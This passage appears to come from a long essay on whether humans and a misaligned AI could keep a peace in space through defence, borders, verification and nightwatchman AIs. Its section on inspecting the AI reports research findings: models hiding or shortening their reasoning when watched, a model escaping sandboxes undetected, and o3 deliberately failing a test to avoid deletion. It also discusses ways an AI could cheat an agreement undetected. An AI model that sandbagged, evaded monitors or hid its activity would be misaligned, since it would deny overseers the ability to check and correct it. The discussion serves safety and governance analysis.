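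Other writers have made the opposite mistake. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, puts the necessary width at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least a thousand times too large. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) rules out lasers between galaxies, but its calculation for a one-kilometre array makes the lit area a thousand times too wide and therefore the light a million times too weak.

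In Millidge's scenario, the attacker fires 10³⁵ watts at one spot, which is about 1% of a galaxy's output, or the output of 250 million stars like the Sun. Overcoming the gravity that holds Earth together takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would need about two milliseconds to destroy it. Millidge says ten microseconds and Wiblin says a few, but all three times are too short for a person to notice. A laser powered by a single star like the Sun would take about six days.

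Another objection in the anonymous critique is that lasers spread across a galaxy could never synchronise, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross it. The delay would matter if the lasers had to work as a single array or react to something together. But 250 million separate arrays could each focus a beam on the same planet, on a timetable agreed long before.

Aiming is much harder than building the lasers. By the time the beam arrives, the attacker's information is five million years out of date. To hit a planet the size of Earth, the attacker has to know the sideways speed of the planet's star to within 40 billionths of a metre per second, and to predict every gravitational tug over that time. Solar collectors around a star are easier to hit. If they fill a circle as wide as Earth's orbit, the attacker can be wrong about the star's speed by about a millimetre per second.

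Targets that move deliberately are much safer. If a habitat changes its speed by 10 metres a second after the attacker's last look at it, it could be anywhere in a circle 1.6 trillion kilometres in radius when the beam arrives. A beam of 10³⁵ watts spread over that circle would be about nine times as strong as sunlight on Earth. A change of 30 metres a second, roughly the speed of a car on a motorway, would weaken the beam to about the strength of sunlight. If the defender had billions of such habitats, the attacker would have to repeat this billions of times.

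Millidge assumes that stars would take too many resources to move, but a defender might be able to move those as well. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* mentions Shkadov thrusters, huge mirrors on one side of a star that use its light to push it, as a way to turn stars into slow weapons. They could also help stars dodge attacks. A star like the Sun would gain only about 10 metres a second in the first million years, but after five million years it could be 0.4 light-years from where the attacker expected it.

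### Projectiles that can steer

Relativistic projectiles are better suited to hitting moving targets because they can steer. A projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light, 100,000 light-years from its target, can reach a habitat one light-year off its course by changing its sideways speed by less than 3 kilometres a second.

But if defenders see the launch, their warning time is (*L*/*c*)(*c*/*v* − 1), where *L* is the distance the projectile travels, *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light would give them 278,000 years of warning, slightly more than Millidge's figure of 250,000.

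| Speed of the projectile | Energy to launch one kilogram | Warning if defenders see the launch | Warning if they first see it one light-year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 3.3 megatons of TNT | 2.5 million years | 1 year |
| 90% | 28 megatons | 278,000 years | 41 days |
| 99% | 131 megatons | 25,000 years | 3.7 days |
| 99.9% | 459 megatons | 2,500 years | 9 hours |

*Projectiles from Andromeda to the Milky Way, ignoring energy lost in the launcher*

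Attackers can therefore gain surprise by using more energy. Travelling at 99% of the speed of light instead of 90% takes nearly five times as much energy per kilogram but cuts the warning time by a factor of eleven.

Gas and dust make very high speeds risky once the projectile reaches the target galaxy. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) puts the highest safe speed among the stars at about 64% of the speed of light. Between galaxies there is so little matter that a spacecraft would mostly hit photons left over from the Big Bang. In gas typical of a galaxy's disc, with one atom per cubic centimetre, collisions would heat the front of a blunt projectile to about 1,200 kelvin at 90% of the speed of light and 2,400 kelvin at 99%, which is above iron's melting point of about 1,800 kelvin. A long, thin projectile would stay cooler.

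In the much thinner gas between galaxies, the same projectile at 90% of light speed would be at about 20 kelvin and very hard to see. It would start to glow once it entered the disc, perhaps 500 to 1,000 light-years from its target. The light would reach the target 55 to 110 years before the projectile, giving that much warning if anyone noticed it.

Defenders could also scatter dust in the projectile's path. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) finds that even natural dust would leave many craters on a fast spacecraft heading for the nearest star, and could melt its surface. At 90% of the speed of light, a grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of 28 kilograms of TNT. A shell with one such grain per square metre, surrounding a planetary system at 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would take the material of one asteroid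 about 120 kilometres across. The dust wouldn't stop a large projectile, but it could damage its sensors, and the impacts would light it up as a target for the defenders' lasers. However, the dust would drift away, and the defenders' own ships would have to avoid it.

### The cost of launching and the cost of deflecting

Millidge's central argument is that defenders only have to push a projectile off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. A projectile that can no longer steer is almost harmless. If an attacker scattered a trillion unguided projectiles over the Milky Way's disc, the chance that any would hit a particular Earth-sized planet would be about 1 in 5 million billion.

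Launching a million-tonne projectile at 90% of the speed of light takes at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, about a third of a second of the Sun's output. Deflecting it would take about a millionth of that, or about 10²⁰ joules by the anonymous critique's estimate. The critique objects that this is too much to call a nudge, but the figure supports Millidge because it is so small compared with the launch energy.

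The critique's estimate also gives the defenders too much time. It assumes they can use the full 4,000 seconds that the projectile takes to reach them from one light-hour away. But the light that reveals the projectile at that distance takes 3,600 seconds to arrive, which leaves them 400 seconds, and their laser beam needs about 190 of those to reach the projectile. To make it miss by 100 kilometres in the remaining 210 seconds, they have to push it sideways at about 475 metres a second, not 25.

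Doing this with the pressure of light alone would take about 3 × 10²⁰ joules. Boiling metal off one side, so that the escaping vapour pushes the projectile the other way, might take only 4 × 10¹⁵ joules. So even with this late warning, launching the projectile takes between 350,000 and 30 billion times as much energy as deflecting it, not counting losses in the lasers. The projectile's speed also helps the defenders, because flying head-on into the beam makes the light 19 times as intense for it as for a stationary target.

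Even this huge advantage doesn't make every star system safe. An attacker can direct its whole galaxy's energy output, about 25 billion times the Sun's, at one star. The star's defenders would be badly outmatched with the less efficient method and would barely hold out with the more efficient one. If they saw the projectiles earlier, about eight light-years away, they could hold off the whole galaxy using light pressure alone.

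That calculation treats the projectiles as passive. Millidge expects them to swerve at random, release decoys and split into swarms near the target. Splitting doesn't change the total push that defenders need to supply, but it multiplies the number of objects they have to find and track. Each gram that gets through at 99% of the speed of light carries kinetic energy equivalent to 131 kilotons of TNT.

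An attacker that can destroy any star system it chooses may still be unable to conquer the galaxy. Suppose wrecking one defended system takes the attacker's entire output for a day, and the neighbours need a thousand years to resettle it. The attacker could then keep about 365,000 of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion systems in ruins at any time, or about two in a million. This seems to me a better reason to expect the defence to win than how few resources deflection takes alone, but it depends on the one-day figure. If one second were enough, about a sixth of the galaxy would be in ruins.

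### Fleets and replicating probes

To take territory, an attacker eventually has to send something that stops, and braking is hard to hide. A million-tonne fleet braking from 90% of the speed of light over a thousand years would shed energy at about 180 times humanity's current rate of energy use. If it braked with rockets, their exhaust would point towards the defenders. The anonymous critique points out that a magnetic sail can brake against thin gas without using fuel. Millidge accepts this but notes that the drag would make the ships glow, so the fleet would still be visible.

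The fleet's supplies would also be millions of light-years behind it. Millidge therefore expects invasions only late in a war, after long bombardment, and expects the invaders to be small replicating probes rather than warships.

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* describes such probes as the best weapon between galaxies, because they draw their energy and materials from the galaxy they attack. They are also much harder to spot. A 15-tonne probe carrying a 30-gram payload, like the one Armstrong and Sandberg describe, would give off only about 30 gigawatts if it took a thousand years to brake from 80% of the speed of light. The defenders would have to watch the whole halo around their galaxy, some 14 million billion cubic light-years, and a single probe that got through could restart the invasion.

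This argument works better for an empty galaxy than for a settled one. Suppose a 30-gram payload lands unnoticed on an asteroid and doubles its mass every year. It reaches about 32,000 tonnes after 30 years and a billion tonnes after 45. Defenders who inspected every asteroid once a decade would probably find it while it was still small enough to destroy easily. Inspecting that many asteroids is a lot of work, but a galaxy-wide civilisation has industry in every system to do it.

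The attacker would also have to trust its probes. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip from Andromeda takes 25 million years, and *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* estimates that cosmic rays would flip every bit in an unprotected memory about eight times on the way. Error correction could probably handle that, but copying errors are a longer-term problem. If 99.9% of copies are perfect, only about 37% of probes are still exact copies after a thousand generations. Some of the rest might abandon the war and just multiply, so a misaligned AI would itself have to find a way to keep its probes aligned with its goals.

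### What a safe galaxy looks like

Millidge's ideal defender takes the hydrogen out of its stars and shares it among billions of habitats, which run on fusion and change course at random every few thousand years. It keeps backups of its factories and stored minds, some of them switched off and cold, in obscure orbits. It treats anything that must stay near a star or a large black hole as expendable. It hardly resembles the usual picture of an advanced civilisation, with a shell of solar collectors around every star.

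According to the anonymous critique, spreading out doesn't hide anyone, because the habitats give off as much waste heat as before. That is true, but an attacker in Andromeda would only know where each habitat was 2.5 million years earlier. The critique is more persuasive about Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind a black hole. Gravity bends light around the hole, so an attacker could aim just past the edge and some of the beam would curve in behind it.

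Taking stars apart and moving habitats around uses energy, and Millidge points out that minds work fastest when their parts are close together, which also makes them good targets. Both sides would have to live with these drawbacks throughout the peace. They couldn't easily agree to give up the lasers instead, because the same arrays can carry power and messages. According to *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (2016), two civilisations with arrays only a kilometre wide could see each other across the observable universe.

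Millidge also wants the defender to be able to strike back, but retaliation works poorly at this distance. It can't arrive until five million years after the attacker fires, which gives the attacker that long to move everything that can move. A very impatient AI wouldn't care about punishment that far in the future, but it also wouldn't care much about winning a galaxy that its ships would need almost three million years to reach. A patient AI would care about punishment, but would have little to fear if it had dispersed properly. Peace between two prepared galaxies therefore depends mainly on the expectation that an attack would fail. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a nuclear attack might succeed and the retaliation would still destroy the attacker.

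### Careless and unequal sides

A civilisation that kept its collectors around its stars could lose nearly all of them in one surprise attack. Light of 10 million watts per square metre, over 7,000 times as strong as sunlight on Earth, would melt most materials. An attacker with 10³⁵ watts could illuminate the collectors around about 140,000 stars at once at this intensity. If ten seconds were enough for each star, it could hit all 200 billion in about five months, before light from the first hits had reached most of the others. Its probes, timed to arrive soon afterwards, could compete with the survivors to rebuild. The attacker would still need to predict the motion of every star, but it could succeed even if it missed many of them.

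A lapse in the defences has to last at least five million years before a rival in Andromeda can exploit it, because news of the lapse takes 2.5 million years to reach the rival and the rival's beams take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The same delay protects new settlements. Settlers might need a few hundred thousand years to fill a galaxy and build its defences, but the rival wouldn't see the first of them arrive until 2.5 million years later, so it could catch them unprepared only by attacking before it saw anyone there.

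Millidge's assumption that the two sides are equal is harder to defend, and the anonymous critique calls the result circular because of it. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes the related point that the balance between offence and defence is specific to a given pair of rivals and a given territory. The two sides would be very unequal if the AI had one galaxy and the human side had most of the billion or so that probes can reach.

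In the earlier example, an attacker with one galaxy could keep two star systems in a million in ruins. With a thousand galaxies, it could keep about 0.2% in ruins, which the defender could survive. With about half a million, it could keep every system in ruins permanently. Humans might therefore be able to conquer the AI's galaxy if they were willing to commit that many galaxies' resources. But most of their galaxies would be at least hundreds of millions of light-years away, so the AI would mainly have to worry about its closer neighbours. By the same arithmetic, humans should be fairly safe from the AI as long as its share stays small.

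A gap in technology could matter more than a gap in size. For example, if the AI could hide its projectiles until they were within a light-hour of their targets and humans could not, it could wreck human systems using far fewer resources than humans would need to wreck its own. Millidge assumes that both sides have reached the limits of technology, which would rule out such a gap, but nobody knows where those limits are. Millidge also leaves out hacking and persuasion, which might bypass all these defences.

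Unknown physics could make even equally matched sides unsafe. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg mentions false vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space drops to a lower energy and destroys everything in a region that grows at nearly the speed of light. Lasers and dispersed habitats would be useless against it. The attacker would gain no resources, so it would be more useful for threats than for conquest. Sandberg considers even this a local problem, because the expansion of the universe carries the most distant regions away too fast for the destruction to reach them, but the attacker's neighbours would have no such protection.

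### Why a paperclip maximiser might stay at home

Millidge applies the analysis to a standard example of a misaligned AI, one that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Once every galaxy had an owner, this AI would use up more resources by invading its neighbours than it could win, so it would end up with fewer paperclips than if it had just converted its own galaxy. If this is right, even an AI that values resources linearly would have no reason to attack, and peace wouldn't require it to keep a promise or care about humans.

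The argument is weaker than it looks, because even an enormous war could use far less energy than a captured galaxy would supply. Suppose the AI uses a tenth of its galaxy's output for fighting over ten million years, which equals one million years of full output. If it wins, it gains a similar galaxy that might shine for another ten billion years, supplying 10,000 times the energy it used. Counting only energy, attacking is worthwhile if the AI thinks its chance of success is above 1 in 10,000. A billion-year siege at the same rate of energy use would raise that threshold only to 1%.

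Millidge's conclusion requires a defender's advantage so large that an invasion has an extremely small chance of success, because an AI whose own galaxy is nearly impossible to conquer would lose little by a failed attack. The chance may well be that small against a dispersed and watchful galaxy of equal size, since the defenders can rebuild far faster than the attacker can destroy. But a paperclip maximiser would have strong reason to attack a galaxy that has clustered around its stars for five million years.

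An attacker might have motives other than gain. Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares above all about preventing suffering and wants to take resources away from a neighbour whose way of life causes it. Humans could be that attacker if the AI filled its galaxy with suffering minds. Wiblin suggests that an attacker with a specific demand could probably get what it wanted using fewer resources by negotiating, and that a war visible across the universe might provoke others to step in. But negotiation wouldn't satisfy an attacker that wanted its neighbour destroyed, and the threat of intervention wouldn't deter one that knew there was nobody else to intervene.

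The paperclip argument also applies only once the galaxies have owners who are ready to defend them. Millidge expects short wars before then, wherever two sides reach the same galaxy at about the same time. Within a single galaxy, the defender's advantage is much smaller. An AI that would leave a neighbouring galaxy alone might still fight humans for the rest of a galaxy it shared with them, so humans would be safer giving it a whole galaxy.

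## Drawing borders and checking that they are kept

Whether the AI receives a galaxy or a few star systems, both sides need to know where its share ends. In the slow expansion that Fearon modelled, no single step was worth a war. A border can stop such expansion if both sides treat the step that crosses it, however small, as different from all the others.

### What makes a line hold

Schelling studied how people arrive at the same answer without talking to each other. If several players can win a prize by silently picking the same number above zero, they tend to choose 1. Its only advantage over 2 is that everyone expects everyone else to think of it. Schelling called this kind of answer a focal point.

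Limits in war can work in the same way. Goldstein quotes Schelling's example of an island. An army that has taken part of the island or a strip of the mainland has no obvious place to stop, but both sides can recognise the coast as a limit. "Except at the water's edge, all movement is a matter of degree," Schelling wrote. Everyone would therefore see an attack across the water as ending the agreement.

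Goldstein describes the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both keep a war limited and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, so self-interest can keep the war limited without goodwill. An obvious line helps both sides become that confident.

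A border also affects which threats people believe. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling treats the national boundary as a rough dividing line between threats that are already credible and threats that a government has to make credible. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had needed to work out whether this was the right policy, whereas declaring war over Poland was a policy decision. By the same reasoning, an AI would believe that humans would fight for Earth, but it might doubt that they would fight for an empty asteroid. If humans want to keep the AI out of unclaimed territory, they may have to settle some of it first.

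### An AI without a country

Schelling thought that a limit works better if it applies to both sides, so that each can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein worries that AIs on Earth would have little of their own comparable to what humans want to protect. Their data centres might stand inside human cities, so nobody could attack the AIs without killing large numbers of people. Armies usually weaken as they move away from home, which helps keep distant countries at peace, but AIs and humans would be using the same cities and networks, so distance wouldn't help them.

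Goldstein suggests that humans voluntarily create a state for AIs, for instance in Antarctica. The two sides could then bargain over its borders and might confine any war to those borders, as the United States and China confined theirs to Korea. Another suggestion, taken from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish "price lists" that match each human city with a computing cluster the AIs would lose for attacking it.

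Antarctica has some advantages as a site for an AI state. Its border would be the coastline, and it has no permanent population to displace. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 also bans military bases there and lets its leading members inspect one another's stations at any time, so an AI state could begin under rules that countries already accept. Missiles based there would still be a danger. Goldstein would prefer the AI state to be a democracy, since democracies rarely fight each other, but this offers little reassurance if all the voters are copies of one misaligned AI.

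The larger difficulty is that an AI state could respect its physical borders while its copies ran in data centres in Seoul and São Paulo. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a memory card and takes about four and a half hours to send over a gigabit connection.

The agreement would need a separate rule about copies of the AI running abroad. A total ban would make the best focal point because even one copy would clearly break it, whereas one copy over a limit of a thousand would differ little from what was allowed. The drawback is that humans could no longer employ the AI in their own data centres.

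### Galaxies as islands

The gap between galaxies is the closest equivalent in space to Schelling's example of water as a boundary. Andromeda is about 25 times as far away as the Milky Way is wide, and there is very little in between that either side would want, so an AI could not creep across by taking one asteroid after another. A replicating probe from either side would have no innocent explanation if it were found in the other side's galaxy.

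The Milky Way has no sharp edge. Its outermost stars thin out gradually, and dozens of small galaxies orbit it, including the Magellanic Clouds, which are roughly 160,000 and 200,000 light-years away. Negotiators could deal with this by dividing up whole groups of galaxies instead of single ones. Andromeda would then be a poor choice for the AI's share, because it belongs to the same group as the Milky Way and the two may eventually merge.

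Anyone drawing a border inside a shared galaxy would have to allow for the movement of the stars. The Sun takes a little over 200 million years to orbit the centre of the Milky Way, and a star half as far out takes about half as long. A border that ran straight out from the centre and moved with the stars on either side would wind into a spiral within a single orbit. A ring-shaped border would last longer, but many stars move thousands of light-years inwards and outwards as they orbit. Small territories would lose their original stars much faster. Neighbouring stars commonly move at about 20 kilometres a second relative to each other, so a territory 100 light-years across would exchange most of its stars with its surroundings in about 1.5 million years.

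The two sides could agree on a list of stars instead of a line. Each star would then be a separate territory with a clear owner. But over a few hundred million years, the AI's stars would mix with everyone else's. If the AI owned one star in a thousand, the nearest AI star to a typical human settlement in the Sun's part of the galaxy would be about 35 light-years away. The settlement would have less than four years' warning of a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light, compared with 278,000 years if the AI lived in Andromeda. The list would also have to say who owns the planets and comets that drift between the stars.

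Another problem is that ships within a galaxy would have many ordinary reasons to pass the other side's stars, so finding one there would prove very little. A crossing between galaxies would be unmistakable if somebody noticed it, but a 15-tonne probe in a galaxy would be much easier to miss than an invasion fleet on a beach.

### What can be seen from afar

A peace would probably require promises about at least five things, and distance affects them differently.

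| Promise | What a distant observer could see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No probes across the border | Very large launchers, large fleets as they brake | Launches of light probes |
| No hidden bases | Heat from large bases | Small bases and any that are switched off |
| No arms build-up | Solar collectors and giant laser arrays | What they are for |
| No forbidden computing | The total heat it gives off | What the computers are running |
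| No secret copies | Almost nothing | Stored copies, and copies on ordinary computers |

*Promises the AI might make, and how well humans could check them without inspectors*

Waste heat is the most useful evidence, because nearly all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat. An AI that enclosed its star in solar collectors would turn visible light into infrared, which astronomers could detect from very far away. It could try to direct the heat away from human telescopes, but this would fail if the telescopes surrounded it.

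Small bases are much easier to hide. An asteroid 10 kilometres across in the main belt absorbs about 16 gigawatts of sunlight and gives it off as heat. A base inside it using 160 megawatts could run about 100,000 of today's most powerful AI chips while adding only 1% to that heat, and it would add none when switched off.

Launches are also hard to pick out once the AI has a large industry. Accelerating a 15-tonne probe like Armstrong and Sandberg's to 80% of the speed of light takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules. An AI with the full output of a star like the Sun could launch one every second using about 1/400,000 of that power. Humans would do better to look for the probes where they arrive, but they could do this only in places they had already settled, which excludes unclaimed galaxies.

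Telescopes can be much more powerful than those in use today. Many small telescopes on satellites, spread over about 100 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, could combine their data into one picture and resolve an object one kilometre wide in Andromeda. A galaxy-wide civilisation could build a great many of them.

The array would be limited by how little light arrives, as well as by its resolution. Even with a total mirror area equal to the Earth's surface, it would collect only about one photon every few hours from a sunlit object of that size. It would be good at mapping enormous structures but poor at finding individual ships, especially those moving unpredictably.

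The picture would also be 2.5 million years out of date, so humans could check only whether the AI had kept its promises in the distant past. If the AI spent a thousand years building weapons, it would finish 2,499,000 years before anyone in the Milky Way saw it start.

Even a perfect, current picture wouldn't show what the equipment was for, because the lasers that could burn a distant habitat are much the same as those that send power between stars in peacetime. A limit on array size might still allow power transmission between stars while preventing attacks on other galaxies. To send power ten light-years to a receiver 2,000 kilometres wide, an array has to be about 115 kilometres wide. To light a circle 300 kilometres in radius in another galaxy, it has to be nearly a million times wider. The AI could use many small arrays as one large one, but any gaps between them would scatter most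 of the light away from the target, so it would have to pack them closely enough for a telescope to notice. The limit wouldn't protect neighbouring stars, because an array big enough to deliver power ten light-years away is also big enough to attack something there.

Computing is even harder to check. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl on Earth, who agrees to use some of his resources to run hedonium (matter devoted to producing pleasure). In return, Andy in Andromeda agrees to run copies of Earl. From space, running hedonium would probably look about the same as running copies of Earl, so Earl couldn't tell whether Andy was keeping the bargain. Likewise, a human observer couldn't tell whether an AI was calculating prime numbers, designing a better version of itself or torturing digital minds.

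Secret copies of the AI may give off no heat. Copies stored in the AI's own territory matter little, since it could make more at any time. Copies on the human side of the border are more dangerous, but humans can at least search their own data centres without anyone's permission.

Good defences also make borders harder to check. The habitats of a well-defended galaxy would be scattered and moving, so an observer could never count them. An AI that had dispersed only to protect itself would therefore look much like one that was hiding an army.

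### Why inspection is dangerous

On-site inspectors could see far more, but what they learn could also help their side attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this dilemma explains why countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive. In their model, an agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack.

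A simplified version of their calculation shows how the AI's speed matters. Suppose that, compared with getting caught cheating, keeping the agreement is worth one unit more to the AI and completing a secret weapon is worth five units more. If a year's secret work has a 2% chance of producing the weapon, inspectors need only about an 8% chance of catching it that year to deter cheating. If the work has a 10% chance of success, they need a 44% chance, and if it has a 20% chance, they have to be certain of catching it. A faster AI would have to accept more intrusive inspections, which would also expose more of its weaknesses.

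Iraq is the most troubling of Coe and Vaynman's examples. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. He had good reason to fear that inspections would expose him to attack, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Humans could easily make the same mistake about an AI that refused inspection because it feared an attack.

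Countries have found it easier to limit things they can count without inspectors. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked for a time because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could see them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly start making bombers. Britain also refused inspections for fear of revealing how few military supplies it had. Most of the equipment an AI would use in space, including launchers, lasers and self-copying factories, is more like aircraft than battleships.

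Better technology can make it easier to check that an agreement is kept. Coe and Vaynman find that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but later agreed to limit them, largely because satellites let each side count the other's missile silos. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that makes an agreement easier to monitor can also make espionage more effective. For example, a telescope that can confirm where the AI's habitats are can also help aim a laser at them.

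Two sides can sometimes design an inspection that reveals very little. When the superpowers negotiated a ban on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The final treaty, in 1987, relied on more limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise the banned type as it left without revealing the details of other missiles. A similar device at an AI's launch site might report only whether a spacecraft carried replicating machinery. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the device, which would be hard for humans if the AI is better at engineering.

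Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a side is complying. If humans and a single AI own everything between them, there is nobody neutral to ask, although humans might try to build an inspector that both sides could trust. (Placing such an AI in every settlement is a matter for the next section.)

Distance changes the dilemma. In the solar system, a complete list of the AI's stations would also be a list of targets. A list from Andromeda would be 2.5 million years old when it arrived, so it would hardly help anyone aim at moving habitats. But it would also arrive far too late to stop a build-up. Some secrets, such as a flaw in the design of the AI's sensors, could still be just as useful millions of years later.

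An article in War on the Rocks identifies another limit of the nuclear comparison. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and would remain vulnerable to each other, but a race to build advanced AI might give the winner a lasting monopoly. A side that still hopes to win outright has less reason to settle for a border and allow inspections. An AI that was quickly growing stronger when it received its grant might have that hope.

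### Inspecting the AI itself

If humans could tell what the AI intended, they wouldn't need to search so many asteroids. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways of checking current systems: auditing a model before release, monitoring it while it works, and investigating if something goes wrong. Developers are well placed to do this because they own the computers and can run a model as often as they like. An AI with its own territory would be much harder to examine.

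Even with these advantages, checking is getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

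Developers often use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This is most reliable when the monitored model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was solving problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

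Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI asked models to alter this reasoning in particular ways. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

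AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

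Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. In 96% of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test. If an AI did this under an agreement that capped its abilities, it would pass inspection even if it had exceeded the cap.

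Some of the evidence suggests that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it set off about half as many serious warnings of misalignment. But a drop in warnings is weaker evidence of good intentions when the model has also become harder to monitor.

OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring, which examines the activity inside a model instead of the text it writes. On a company's own computers, this might make up for some of what monitors are losing. Using it on an AI in its own star system would require the AI to give humans access to its internal workings. Anyone with a complete copy of the AI could then test manipulations and attacks on the copy until one worked, so even an AI that meant to keep the peace would have good reason to refuse.

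## Enforcing the division across light-years

If humans discover that the AI has broken the agreement, the simplest response is to punish it by attacking something it owns or withholding something it expected to receive. But if the two sides are *L* light-years apart, the delay *T* between the breach and the punishment is at least 2*L* years.

If the AI discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, a punishment *T* years away deters it only e^(−*rT*) times as much as an immediate one.

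| Distance | Shortest delay | AI discounts by 10% a year | 1% a year | A millionth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 43% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | Almost nothing | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | Nothing | Nothing | 82% |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | Nothing | Nothing | 0.7% |

*How much of a punishment's deterrent effect survives the delay*

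Even an AI that values all years equally may discount a delayed punishment if it thinks that humans could lose interest, make a new deal or die out before the punishment arrives. If the chance of this is one in a million each year, the AI would discount a punishment sent to Andromeda by more than 99%. Humans might well lose interest, since punishing a five-million-year-old breach would use up resources without undoing it.

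Humans could halve the delay by keeping something the AI values in their own galaxy, where they could destroy it as soon as they heard about the breach. At a discount rate of a millionth a year, that would raise the deterrent effect from 0.7% to about 8%.

Trade across such distances has the same problem. In Forethought's example, Earl promises to run hedonium for Andy, and Andy promises to run copies of Earl in return. After two million years, Earl learns that Andy never ran the copies. Earl can stop running hedonium, but Andy has already had two million years of it. The news may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners.

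Suppose each of them gives up one unit a year to keep the bargain and gets two in return. Keeping it leaves Andy one unit better off every year, while cheating gets him two units a year until Earl finds out and stops, and nothing after that. If *c* is the amount given up each year, *b* the amount received each year, *T* the number of years until Earl stops, and *r* Andy's yearly discount rate, Andy does at least as well by keeping the bargain only if e^(−*rT*) is at least *c*/*b*. With these numbers, he has to discount the future by less than about 0.000035% a year.

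If Andy were perfectly patient, cheating would not tempt Andy, because over ten billion years honest trade would be worth ten billion units and cheating only four million.

Patience doesn't help if the gain from cheating is permanent. An AI that secretly sent probes to a thousand unclaimed galaxies could settle and fortify them before any human fleet arrived. The same advantage that protects prepared human galaxies from invasion would make the stolen ones hard to retake. If cheating lets the AI win a war, there may be nobody left to punish it.

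### A guard in every settlement

Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and prevent violations. It cites an observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long.

The proposal is to put a nightwatchman AI in every settlement. This would be a superintelligence with a narrow mandate and enough power to enforce a few shared rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only enforces contracts and protects people and their property. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes something similar, and mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were working on nearly the same idea in 2022.

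Forethought credits its version to a supplement on space governance that accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star might have to carry a nightwatchman, which would stop the colony from seizing others' resources. In *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

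In Forethought's design, the guard travels on the probe, so it arrives before the colony has built anything. As the colony grows, the guard monitors heavy industry and any new superintelligence. Each new superintelligence must either share the guard's goals or be unable to interfere with it. No probe may leave without a copy of the guard on board, so the system spreads as fast as settlement does. The guard, or a delegate it trusts, would probably also have to audit how the colony uses its computers.

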